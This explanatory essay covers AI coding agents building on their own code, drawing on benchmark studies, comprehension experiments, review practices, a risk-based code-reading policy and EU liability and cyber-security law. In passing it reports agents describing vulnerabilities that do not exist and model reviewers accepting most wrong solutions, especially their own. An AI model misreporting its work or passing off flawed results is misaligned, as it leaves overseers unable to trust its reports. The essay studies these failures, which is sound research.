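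This explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had a model examine 262 cases in which only the human version worked and the agent's functions differed substantively from the original. The difference usually remained after the second change, but the model linked it to the failing test in only 54 cases (21%). Most of the other failures remain unexplained.

### How an agent's program changes as it grows

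CodeThread stops after two steps. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over more steps as they extend their own programs. It has 36 problems with three to eight steps each, 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In later steps it adds, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and support for three more languages. An agent that writes its first version around Python will have to rework it at least twice. At each step, the agent gets only the new specification and its existing code, and it never sees the tests.

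None of the 15 models completed every step of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests, including those carried over from earlier steps, at 14.8% of the steps. The share of steps at which agents passed the tests of core features fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. The agents' existing code may have made it harder to build more, but the later steps may also have been harder in themselves, and no people attempted the same problems for comparison.

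The researchers also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the combined weight of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the combined weight of all functions. For example, a program might have one function of complexity 12 and 36 lines, which weighs 12 × √36 = 72, and eight functions of complexity 3 and 9 lines, which weigh 9 each, or 72 in total. Its erosion is 72 ÷ 144, or 50%. If an agent adds a feature by growing the large function to complexity 20 and 64 lines, that function weighs 160 and erosion rises to 160 ÷ 232, or 69%. If the agent instead writes two new functions of complexity 4 and 16 lines,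 which weigh 16 each, erosion falls to 72 ÷ 176, or 41%.

The agents usually made the large function larger. Erosion rose in 77% of their runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. The function handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where one helper function would have been enough.

Orlanski and colleagues compared these programs with 473 Python projects on GitHub:

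| | Agents' programs | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

They also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the human projects. That figure is hard to interpret because a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a step in a project's history can be a one-line correction. The averages are a better comparison, although the GitHub projects include mature programs that their owners had years to clean up.

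When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, the average erosion of GPT-5.5's programs fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average, and verbosity fell from 32% to 21%. With most models, the code started out better but still got worse from step to step. But the tidier programs did not work better. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 9.2% of the steps, down from 14.8%, and neither of the other two models tested with it improved. If eroded code were the main reason agents failed at later steps, cleaner code should have helped, though perhaps there were too few steps for the benefit to show.

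The researchers asked for good structure but did not enforce it. Martin's Cleaner agent can't pass code on until the code meets fixed limits, and a complexity limit would have blocked that 240-line function.

Agents don't reliably simplify code even when that is their stated aim. Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, searched about 1.4 million commits by coding agents for messages with words such as "readability" and "clarity". Only 0.3% had one. In 403 of these commits to Python code, the researchers compared the files before and after:

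- The Maintainability Index, which combines length, complexity and the number of different symbols in the code, got worse in 56.1% of commits.
- Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in only 9.7%.
- The number of lines rose in 71.5%.

Complexity rarely fell, even though complicated logic was the problem the agents most often set out to fix in a sample of the commits. But the median change in the Maintainability Index was only −0.12 on a scale of 100, and some commits probably added features as well as tidying code. The measures can also penalise a real improvement, since splitting a function of complexity 10 into clearer functions of 5 and 6 raises the total to 11. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that such measures don't capture qualities like clarity of purpose, and nobody asked programmers whether the new versions were easier to read.

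### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. Cuadron and Gupta built its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, at Amazon from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They found changes that developers had made to a program and its tests together, and turned each into a request. Models wrote the specifications from the developers' tests, and three models from different companies had to accept the final wording. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, and the developers' own code passes every test in all of them.

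An agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and works on the code that its previous request left behind. It can write and run its own tests, but it never sees the hidden ones, and nobody tells it whether it succeeded. A chain is complete if the final program passes every hidden test. Ten models tried each chain eight times:

| Model | Chains completed | Completed without a failure along the way |
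|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% |

On average, the agents completed 95% of requests when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of chains. Much of that gap is arithmetic. If an agent fails a share *h* of requests, and its failures are independent, its chance of getting through 20 without a failure is:

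(1 − h)²⁰

For h = 5%, this is 36%. The agents did better because completion depends on the final program, and they sometimes repaired an earlier failure. They had no failures in just under 40% of chains.

In chains with no earlier failures, the agents failed at about 3% to 6% of requests, depending on the model. At those rates, the formula gives the share of 20-request chains completed without a failure as 54% (0.97²⁰) and 29% (0.94²⁰), close to the best and worst results in the right-hand column. To complete 90% of chains without a failure, an agent would have to fail at only about one request in 190.

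The failure rate rose slightly along the chain, though Cuadron and Gupta describe it as roughly constant. GPT-6 Astra's rate doubled from 3.3% over the first five requests to 6.7% over the last five, Claude Fable 5's went from 4.1% to 4.6%, and no model's rate fell. This may be because later requests are harder, or because the program becomes harder to work on as it grows.

In 44% of first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before, usually a feature it had added itself. For example, in cleo, a toolkit for building command-line programs, request 8 asked for three decorators (labels that a programmer attaches to a function), two of which had to work when used alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. GPT-5.6 checked the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", concluded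 that nobody could be relying on them yet, and redesigned them. The new versions worked together, but the two that had worked alone no longer did.

A test from request 8 would have caught this. In most real projects that test would be in the codebase, but BOBA-Bench hides it from the agent. Leaving the tests from earlier requests visible raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for the two models with reliable data. A team that keeps its tests should therefore get somewhat better results than these.

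A model that reran suspicious cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests, about one in six, to benchmark tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it, so the completion rates are probably a little too low.

### Bad code or unnoticed mistakes?

A chain could fail because the agent's code is hard to build on or because it contains unnoticed mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta tested these possible causes separately.

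Researchers let an agent retry each earlier request until its code passed all the hidden tests. They then compared its success on the next request when it started from that code with its success when it started from the developers' code. Across 11 models, success was between 3.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher with the agent's code, and 1 point lower on average. The gap didn't grow steadily with the number of earlier requests, which went up to 14.

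In a test of five models, when an agent had failed a request without knowing it and went on to the next, its failure rate on the new request was on average 18 points higher than after a request that had passed. The comparison counted only failures of the new request's own tests.

Part of that increase arises because hard requests tend to follow each other. For three models, the researchers therefore had the agent attempt the same requests from the developers' code:

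| Model | Failed, starting from the developers' code | Failed, starting from an unnoticed mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 points |

The harm from the mistake itself is therefore about 9 to 19 points. The result for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two results are clear. Mistakes also tend to persist. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

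The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but for 59% of the requests they got wrong, they had submitted after a passing test run. As with the refund rule, an agent that misunderstands a request will usually test for the wrong thing.

### Who can notice the mistake?

A second agent may not catch what the first one missed. The researchers gave each of the ten models 1,090 wrong solutions and 1,090 correct ones to the same requests and asked it to accept or reject each solution. The models could run the code and write tests, but on average they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

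Seven of the models were too lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The three GPT models were too strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with about 58% of its verdicts right. Each GPT model also accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong solutions but only 37% to 52% of those by other models, although it wasn't told who had written them. A team that uses a model as a reviewer should at least pick one that didn't write the code.

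This was a hard test of reviewing because the agent that wrote each wrong solution had already accepted it, and some solutions were probably marked wrong only because a test was unfair. Reviewers would likely do better on a mix that included obvious mistakes, but those are the mistakes a team needs least help with.

Telling the agent that verification had failed worked better. The researchers did this after each failed request except the last, without saying what was wrong, and let the agent try once to repair the program. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained most, from 46.4% to 68.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 1.1 points. The improvement was statistically clear for seven of the ten models.

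The repairs added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, partly because the agent started each repair in a new conversation and had to relearn the code. In a related experiment, starting a new conversation without the message didn't help, so the benefit came from telling the agent that something was wrong.

When the message named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one attempt, compared with 16.8% when it was told only that something had failed. Repeating the vague message up to four times raised the repair rate to only 28.8%. In other runs, where the agent kept its conversation, the researchers sometimes sent the message after correct work too. False alarms on one in ten correct requests lowered completion by at most 2 points, but false alarms on half of them removed most of the benefit.

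In the experiment, the message came from hidden tests that are right nearly all the time, and no team has those. But people can notice that something is wrong without reading code. The shop's owner could try a refund after each request and report any failure. Cuadron and Gupta recommend doing this before asking for the next feature, because a repaired mistake no longer seemed to harm later work. After a repair, the next request failed no more often than after a request that had passed the first time. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of repair somewhat, because the mistakes that agents manage to repair may be the less serious ones.

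### Do CodeThread and BOBA-Bench conflict?

CodeThread found that agent code was a worse base to build on than human code, by 5.5 points on average, and BOBA-Bench found a gap of about 1 point. In both experiments, the agent's code had passed tests before anyone built on it. Several differences could explain the results.

The models in BOBA-Bench are newer and stronger, which probably matters but can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 showed no overall gap in CodeThread, while Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap among BOBA-Bench's ten main models. BOBA-Bench's tasks were also easier. Agents starting from human code completed about 95% of them, compared with roughly half in CodeThread, so BOBA-Bench had less room for a difference to appear.

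The tests probably matter more. In CodeThread, the rewritten functions only had to pass the project's existing tests, and an agent could change what happens to a missing date without failing any of them. In BOBA-Bench, each request came with tests for the behaviour it asked for, and the specification described what those tests would check, so more of the behaviour that later requests relied on had been specified and tested.

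BOBA-Bench also leaves out some cases in which agent code might have looked worse. Depending on the model, between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects dropped out of the comparison because the agent never got its earlier requests right, even with retries. The researchers also removed 14 chains from the whole benchmark because a model failed a test when building on its own code but passed it when building on the developers' code. They concluded that these tests assumed details of the developers' code that no specification mentioned.

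Removing those chains is fair to the agents, but CodeThread counts the same pattern as poor maintainability. If the shop never said that a missing purchase date should cause an error, a later failure is arguably the fault of the specification, though the shop still ends up with an empty list.

The two results are consistent if agent code is nearly as good a base as human code where the tests cover what later work relies on, and a worse one where they don't. Running CodeThread with current models and stricter tests would check this. If it holds, a team that judges code by conformance would need tests that cover both what the current request asks for and what the next one will need, which nobody can fully know in advance.

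BOBA-Bench also doesn't measure whether people can read the code, only whether programs pass fixed tests. Its programs are small. Half of the projects had no more than about 420 lines of Python at the start of their first chain, so an agent could read everything before each change. The million-line product at OpenAI is a very different case. A main function that grows sixfold in eight steps could also cause trouble long after the twentieth request. In all of these experiments, an agent made the next change, and no person had to take over the code.

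## What should people still read, and what is lost if they read nothing?

Even when agents write all the code, a person sometimes has to step in, for example when the agent can't repair a fault or customers want to know what went wrong. Programmers used to prepare for this without meaning to, by writing the code and reviewing each other's changes.

Code review does more than find errors. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers asked developers why they reviewed code. Finding defects was the top answer, but only 14% of the 570 review comments that the researchers classified were about defects. In the rest, reviewers taught colleagues, shared background, suggested better approaches or defended the team's habits. The number of comments doesn't measure their value, since one comment about a security hole can matter more than fifty about style.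 Still, tests don't replace the teaching and shared background that a team gets from review.

### How well do people know code that a model wrote?

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers could find errors in code by reading it. Each participant first wrote one small Java function alone, produced another with help from a chat model, and read only the description of a third. All the functions passed the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted small errors in them, as in mutation testing, and asked the participants to find the errors. The participants did not know in advance that they would have to do this.

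| | Wrote it alone | Used a chat model | Had never seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found errors that participants credited to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Average time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |

Using the model saved about ten minutes of programming, and searching for errors afterwards took only half a minute longer. But participants missed one error in five in the code they had produced with the model, compared with about one in nine in code they had written themselves. They missed a third of the errors in code they had never seen, which is the closest match to a team that reads only specifications. The participants worked on single functions and could neither run them nor ask a model for help, so the times are a poor guide to how long it takes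 to find faults in a large system with an agent's help.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users met more of the requirements but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. All the students then had to extend their game without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did only slightly better than the others despite starting from better code, and they did worse once the analysis adjusted for that head start.

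Reviewing the agent's edits may help. The seven students who at some point accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by typing the next request. However, the first group already knew more about web programming, and even they scored below the average of the students who had written their own code. Asking the agent to explain the code didn't obviously help. The six students who did so averaged 64%, though confused students may have been the most likely to ask.

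Both experiments used models that are weak by today's standards. A better agent needs fewer corrections, which could leave its user knowing even less about the code, but it might also write code closer to what the user expects. The evidence is also mixed. Oertel and colleagues list two smaller studies, with 15 and 21 participants, that found little or no difference in understanding.

Agent-written code is rarely hard to read. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files from agents' pull requests and rated more than 90% of the language features in them as basic. A programmer can follow almost any single line but doesn't know why it is there or what else depends on it.

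In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) defines the term as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anybody understands. The typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Osmani doubts that anyone reads eight times as much code carefully. The experiments measured what individuals know about small programs, so the damage to a whole team's shared understanding is plausible but still mostly inferred.

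### When something breaks

Suppose the shop starts paying refunds twice. The payment company has become slow, and the shop's program sends a request again if it gets no reply within ten seconds. A developer who once reviewed that code might remember this and check it first. A developer who has read nothing can ask an agent, which may find the cause just as quickly, but the developer then has to decide whether the agent is right. Switching off the repeat requests stops the double refunds only if those requests are the cause, and it leaves a customer without a refund whenever a request is lost.

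There is good reason to think people can get by without having read the code beforehand. *Balancing AI tensions*, from DORA, a research programme on software teams, describes developers using AI to navigate unfamiliar programs and summarise logs, which can shorten hours of research. Companies also depended on code that nobody understood long before agents existed. Deslandes (2026), in *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried*, describes Undo, a company that finds expensive bugs in code written 30 years ago by engineers nobody can trace.

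Undo also paid the research firm Coleman Parkes to carry out a survey on the subject. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the survey found that agents had sped up writing code but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintenance. Undo has an obvious interest in this result because it sells recordings of what a program did while it ran. It claims that agents with these recordings find the cause of a fault up to 100 times faster than before, and that agents with only source code and logs give plausible but wrong answers on complex code.

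Other companies that sell tools for monitoring or debugging running software have published similar surveys, and IT Brief UK reports two of them. In New Relic's survey, nearly 62% of technology leaders said their teams often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, and 82% of respondents had seen at least one production failure linked to such code in six months. In Lightrun's, 43% of AI-generated code needed manual debugging in production after passing earlier tests. None of these figures comes with a comparison for human-written code, and a company that ships a lot of code from any source will probably have at least one failure in six months.

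One survey result is evidence against reading code as the remedy. SecurityBrief UK reports that 60% of the leaders who run such systems named poor visibility of the running software as the main obstacle to resolving incidents. If they are right, a record of every request to the payment company would help the shop's developer more on Saturday night than having read the code in March.

People still need skill to judge an agent's explanation, and they may lose that skill too. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those who had AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Scientific American reports that the gap was widest on questions about debugging.

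### Behaviour that nobody specified

A scenario covers something that its author thought of, while an attacker looks for the cases that the author left out. Suppose customers of the shop can look up a refund by its number, and an agent writes one of these two functions:

```python
# Version 1
def show_refund(user, number):
    return refunds[number]

# Version 2
def show_refund(user, number):
    refund = refunds[number]
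    if refund.customer != user:
        raise NotAllowed()
    return refund
```

Both versions pass the scenario in which Maria opens refund 1041 and sees that her $40 is on its way. But with version 1, she can change the number to 1042 and see somebody else's name and address. A reviewer reading version 1 may well notice that the function receives `user` and never uses it.

A team could catch this hole without a reviewer. Static analysis can flag the unused value, and a property-based test can check that no customer sees another customer's refund. But someone has to enable the rule or think of the property, while a reader can notice a problem that no one thought to check for.

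In February 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a security failure that its users could have missed. Slides from Essence of Software report that its database key was in the JavaScript code sent to every visitor's browser, and that the site exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. The site could still work normally for its users with the database key exposed. *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, explains that people who never read the code miss such problems because they describe what they see on the screen, while the agent works on code they don't see.

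It is harder to find out how often agents leave such holes. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' "silent" pull requests, which maintainers accepted or rejected without discussion, and found that 98.5% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. That is reassuring about the typical change, but an attacker needs only one hole. If half of the remaining 1.5% added a vulnerability, then 1,500 such pull requests, about as many as OpenAI's team merged for its million-line product, would add about 11. They might also fix about as many, since agents introduced and repaired the common types equally often. A change's effect on security made no difference to whether maintainers accepted it, so any checking they did without comment did not filter out the harmful changes.

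Vendors' figures are far more alarming. Dubach repeats Veracode's claim that 45% of AI-generated code in its tests contained a vulnerability from a standard list of common ones, and CodeRabbit's claim that such code has 2.74 times as many vulnerabilities as code written by people. Both companies sell code-checking products. Tests for vulnerabilities also probably use tasks in which they can easily arise, whereas most changes to a real project offer little opportunity for them.

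A team also cannot rely on agents to report vulnerabilities. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) notes that agents often propose security changes, some of which describe vulnerabilities that do not exist.

### How people review agents' changes now

Many open-source projects already accept changes with no sign that a person examined them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only by other agents, and 16% showed some human involvement.

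It would be easy to blame this on the agents, but people's own pull requests in the same projects fared little better:

| In projects with both kinds of pull request | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Some recorded human involvement | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people reviewed it, as a share of reviewed requests | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that gave an agent an instruction | 25.9% | 1.6% |

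The main difference is in the kinds of comments people left. On agents' changes, about a quarter of their comments were commands to an agent, such as "fix this", and only two-thirds were ordinary review comments, a category that includes "looks good to me" and "thanks". The 61% does not measure unread code, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and leave no comment. Duma and colleagues also did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

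When people do review agents' code, they seem to work somewhat harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they initially trusted agents' pull requests less. They wanted credible evidence that somebody had validated the change, and a person who was clearly accountable for it. The survey recorded opinions about reviewing, and the GitHub records suggest that practice is often more relaxed.

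### Read everything, something or nothing?

*The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, from Three Dots, gives another reason to read code that people have to answer for. People discover unusual cases when they write code by hand, and they lose this chance when they receive finished code. Yet its author often doesn't read user interface code, as long as the interface looks right and works. He recommends keeping such code separate from the critical parts and saving attention for those.

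Two years ago, Osmani advised people to review every line of generated code. He now thinks that every change needs some review, possibly by an agent, and a person responsible for the decision to ship it, but that this person does not need to read every line. He thinks how soon a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. He discloses that he helps build a coding tool.

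Thorsten Ball, who also builds coding agents, predicts that "code review will die". StrongDM's rules already forbid human review, and Martin reads almost none of his agents' code. They can point out that human reviewers miss bugs. According to an Anthropic analysis that Osmani cites, a model reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its site claude.ai before they reached users. Osmani observes that most of those bugs had got past people who reviewed the change carefully. But the analysis includes only bugs that reviewers missed, so it can't show how many they caught.

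Hurried reading is the hardest practice to defend because it takes time and gives false confidence. Osmani describes a post, seen more than eight million times, by an engineer at a large company who spent the working day pressing Enter on code that nobody read. The team gave up the benefits of reading but hadn't built the checks that Ball and Martin rely on.

### One way to divide the reading

A team could use the two downsides Osmani describes to write a policy. The following version for the online shop is an illustration that nobody has tested in an experiment. It is based on whether the shop can reverse a mistake, how many people the mistake could harm, and how good the tests are.

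| | A weekly refund report for staff | A refund limit of 60 days instead of 30 | Customers stay logged in for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the shop reverse a mistake? | Yes, by correcting the report | Partly: it can pay customers it wrongly refused, but may not recover overpayments | No: it can't take back data that an intruder has copied |
| Whom could a mistake harm? | A few employees | Customers who ask for refunds before someone notices | Every customer with an account |
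| How good are the tests? | Weak, but the accounts contain the correct totals | Strong: the owner approved cases for days 30, 31, 60 and 61 | Weak: they cover only customers who log in as intended |
| What does a person read? | No code, only one week's figures beside the accounts | The test cases and the lines that use the limit | The whole change and the login code it relies on |

Comparing the report with the accounts takes a few minutes and checks the result directly, while reading the code would take longer and be weaker evidence that the result is correct.

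Tests do most of the checking for the refund limit, but a person still reads the lines that use it, because the tests may not cover everything that depends on it. If an earlier agent wrote the number 30 separately into the notice that shows customers their remaining days, a person can find it in seconds by searching the code. The shop could read less if it made mistakes easier to reverse, for instance by holding refunds of more than $500 for a day so that staff can cancel them.

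Someone needs to read the login change as an attacker would, checking, for example, whether a stolen phone stays logged in after its owner changes the password and what happens on a shared computer in a library. The shop should turn each answer into a test. Someone still needs to read the code next time, even if it passes those tests, because the next security hole will probably be somewhere else.

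Such a policy can still save most of the effort. Suppose agents make 100 changes a week, each 200 lines long, and 80 are like the report, 15 like the refund limit and 5 like the login change. If a person reads only 20 lines of each refund change and all of each login change, they read 300 + 1,000 = 1,300 of the 20,000 lines, or 6.5%, plus any surrounding code they need to understand the changes.

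The policy fails if somebody puts a change in the wrong column. A request for a harmless report could lead an agent to send every customer's address to the browser, even if the page doesn't display it. The shop should therefore sort changes by the files and data they touch, not by how the request describes them. A program can do much of this sorting if login, payments and customer data each have their own part of the codebase, with rules that stop other code from bypassing it.

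Sorting changes by risk also does little for shared understanding, because people could go for months without seeing large parts of the program. The shop could measure the loss by borrowing Oertel and colleagues' method. Every few months, someone would plant a fault in a test copy of the payment system, and the developer on call would have to find it using the agents and recordings available on a real Saturday night. If that took four hours, the shop would need better recordings or more reading.

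## Who answers for code that nobody has read?

When software does harm, people ask who is responsible. They may mean who approved the release, who can explain the failure or who has to pay for the damage.

When people reviewed each other's code, the person who approved a change had usually read it and could partly explain how it worked. If nobody on a team reads the code, somebody can still approve a release and the company can still pay for any damage. The ability to explain the software is easiest to lose, as happened with the students who felt responsible for defects in code that most of them could not fully explain.

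### A lamp that overheats

Suppose it is spring 2028 and the online shop sells a lamp under its own name. The lamp connects to a phone app and receives software updates. Its specification requires it to switch off above 90 °C, and an agent writes this for the next update:

```python
def too_hot(sensor, last_reading):
    reading = sensor.read()
    if reading is None:      # the sensor did not reply
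        reading = last_reading
    return reading > 90
```

One test checks that the lamp switches off at 95 °C, and another checks that it stays on at 60 °C. Both pass, and the shop releases the update. Three weeks later, the sensor in Maria's lamp breaks just after reporting 60 °C. The program keeps using that number, so the lamp never switches off, and it burns her desk.

The shop then tries to trace what happened:

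| Record | What it shows | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Lena approved the 90 °C rule in January | It doesn't cover a broken sensor, and nobody noted whether she had thought of one |
| Tests | The lamp passed at 60 °C and 95 °C | The simulated sensor always replied |
| Coding agent's log | The agent reused the last reading so that a late reply wouldn't make the lamp flicker | It doesn't show whether the agent considered a sensor that never replies |
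| Reviewing agent's log | "No problems found" | It doesn't list what the agent checked |
| Approval | Omar released the update after all tests passed | Nobody had told him about the reused reading |

Omar approved the release, but blaming him for a decision he never saw would be unfair and wouldn't prevent the next accident. Once somebody discovered the broken sensor, a programmer or another agent could explain the fault in minutes. It is harder to establish why the agent chose this solution, because its note about flickering is text it generated and may not give the real cause. But people also give unreliable accounts of their reasons, and old programs often come with no explanation, so the shop has a better record than many companies had before agents existed.

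### What the Stanford article argues

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses StrongDM, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. It argues that existing law assumes "someone, somewhere, looked at the work", and identifies three gaps.

If a security product fails because of an error that nobody saw, it isn't obvious whether the engineers, the company that developed the model or the seller should be liable.

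Disclosure is another problem. A seller can truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the product, that other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and that it scored above a threshold. This information is of little use to the customer because no industry standard defines a sufficient score and no audit method covers software made this way.

The last gap is in contracts, where sellers still supply software "AS IS" with almost the same disclaimers as when engineers wrote and reviewed every line. The article suggests that a confident seller could instead offer a warranty tied to its satisfaction score or to the accuracy of its copied services. According to the article, nobody has done this, partly because insurers have no category for such software and investors would see the warranty as an unnecessary risk.

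The article's claim that no human wrote the tests goes too far, since it also describes StrongDM's engineers as designing specifications and curating scenarios. The engineers looked at some of the work, so the question is whether they looked at enough.

Its most convincing point is about disclosure. A single satisfaction score can hide serious failures, so a customer would need separate results for each scenario and evidence of how often the model judge is wrong. The points about liability and contracts depend more on which law applies and what kind of harm occurred.

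### Maria's claim under EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), fills part of the liability gap. Under the directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and whoever develops it is a manufacturer. Source code on its own is not a product, because the directive classes it as information. Liability therefore depends on how safe the finished product is, regardless of how readable its code is.

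Maria would have to prove that the lamp was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She would not have to prove that anybody was careless, so her claim doesn't depend on whether anyone read the code. The shop counts as the manufacturer because it put its name on the lamp, even if another company built it.

Maria probably couldn't use the directive against the company that supplied the coding agent. The maker of a defective component can be liable, but the agent was a tool for writing the lamp's program, not part of the lamp. The directive doesn't discuss coding agents, so a court might have to settle this. A model that ran inside the lamp would more clearly be a component.

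A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The lamp passed its tests and met the shop's own specification, but that would be no defence, because people can reasonably expect a lamp to stay safe when a sensor breaks.

The shop's records matter because Maria can't see how the lamp works. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the shop to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand, while protecting trade secrets. The directive also requires the court to presume that the lamp was defective in several situations:

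- The shop fails to disclose the evidence.
- The lamp breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- The case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and Maria shows that a defect is likely.

The shop may try to disprove the presumption, but it will struggle if nobody there can explain the program. The shop can therefore lose money in court because nobody understands its code, even though the law never required anyone to read it.

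Other defences look weak. The shop can't argue that the lamp was safe when Maria bought it, because the shop controlled the update that made it unsafe. Under the directive, it could escape liability by proving that the defect was undiscoverable even with the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the shop itself knew. But disconnecting the sensor during a test would have revealed the fault. An "AS IS" clause would not help, because manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

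However, the directive leaves out much of what can go wrong with software. Maria could claim for the desk, unless she used it only for work, but not for the lamp itself. Only people can claim, so a company couldn't claim if an attacker entered its servers through faulty access software. The directive also doesn't cover the money the shop loses to double refunds or a leak of customers' addresses, although other laws may apply. For much of the software that businesses sell each other, including StrongDM's kind, the gap that the Stanford article describes is still left to contracts and national law.

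The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for countries to adopt the necessary national laws. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial update could probably bring one under the new rules.

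### What manufacturers have to document

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates how manufacturers secure their products before anything goes wrong. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, including the lamp, its app and any remote service that the lamp needs to work. An ordinary shopping website falls outside it. Among other things, manufacturers must:

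- assess the security risks and use the assessment throughout design, development and maintenance
- release the product without known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit
- carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of its security
- list the software components it contains, at least those it uses directly
- fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter
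- keep technical documentation, including test reports, for at least ten years

The security requirements don't specify whether a "review" means that a person reads the source code. StrongDM could argue that agents constantly review its products. A regulator could reply that a review that misses most faults isn't effective, whoever does it. The company's argument would be weak if it hadn't tested its reviewing agents, especially as ten models did little better than guessing when they judged difficult solutions in BOBA-Bench.

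The manufacturer must also declare that the product meets the requirements, and by doing so takes responsibility for compliance. The standard declaration has spaces for a name, job title and signature, so somebody has to sign it on the company's behalf, but that person need not have read the product's code.

StrongDM sells software for managing privileged access, which is on the act's list of important products that face a stricter assessment. Under one of the act's procedures, an outside body examines the design documents and samples of the product's critical parts. Breaking the main requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

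The reporting rules already apply, even to products that were on sale before the rules took effect. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must send a warning within 24 hours and describe the general nature of the vulnerability within 72. It must then send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The broken temperature sensor would not trigger these rules, since it isn't a security problem. But if attackers were sending false temperatures to the lamps, the shop would have three days to give a basic explanation of a program that nobody there had read. Agents could help, but the shop would still have to decide whether their explanation was right.

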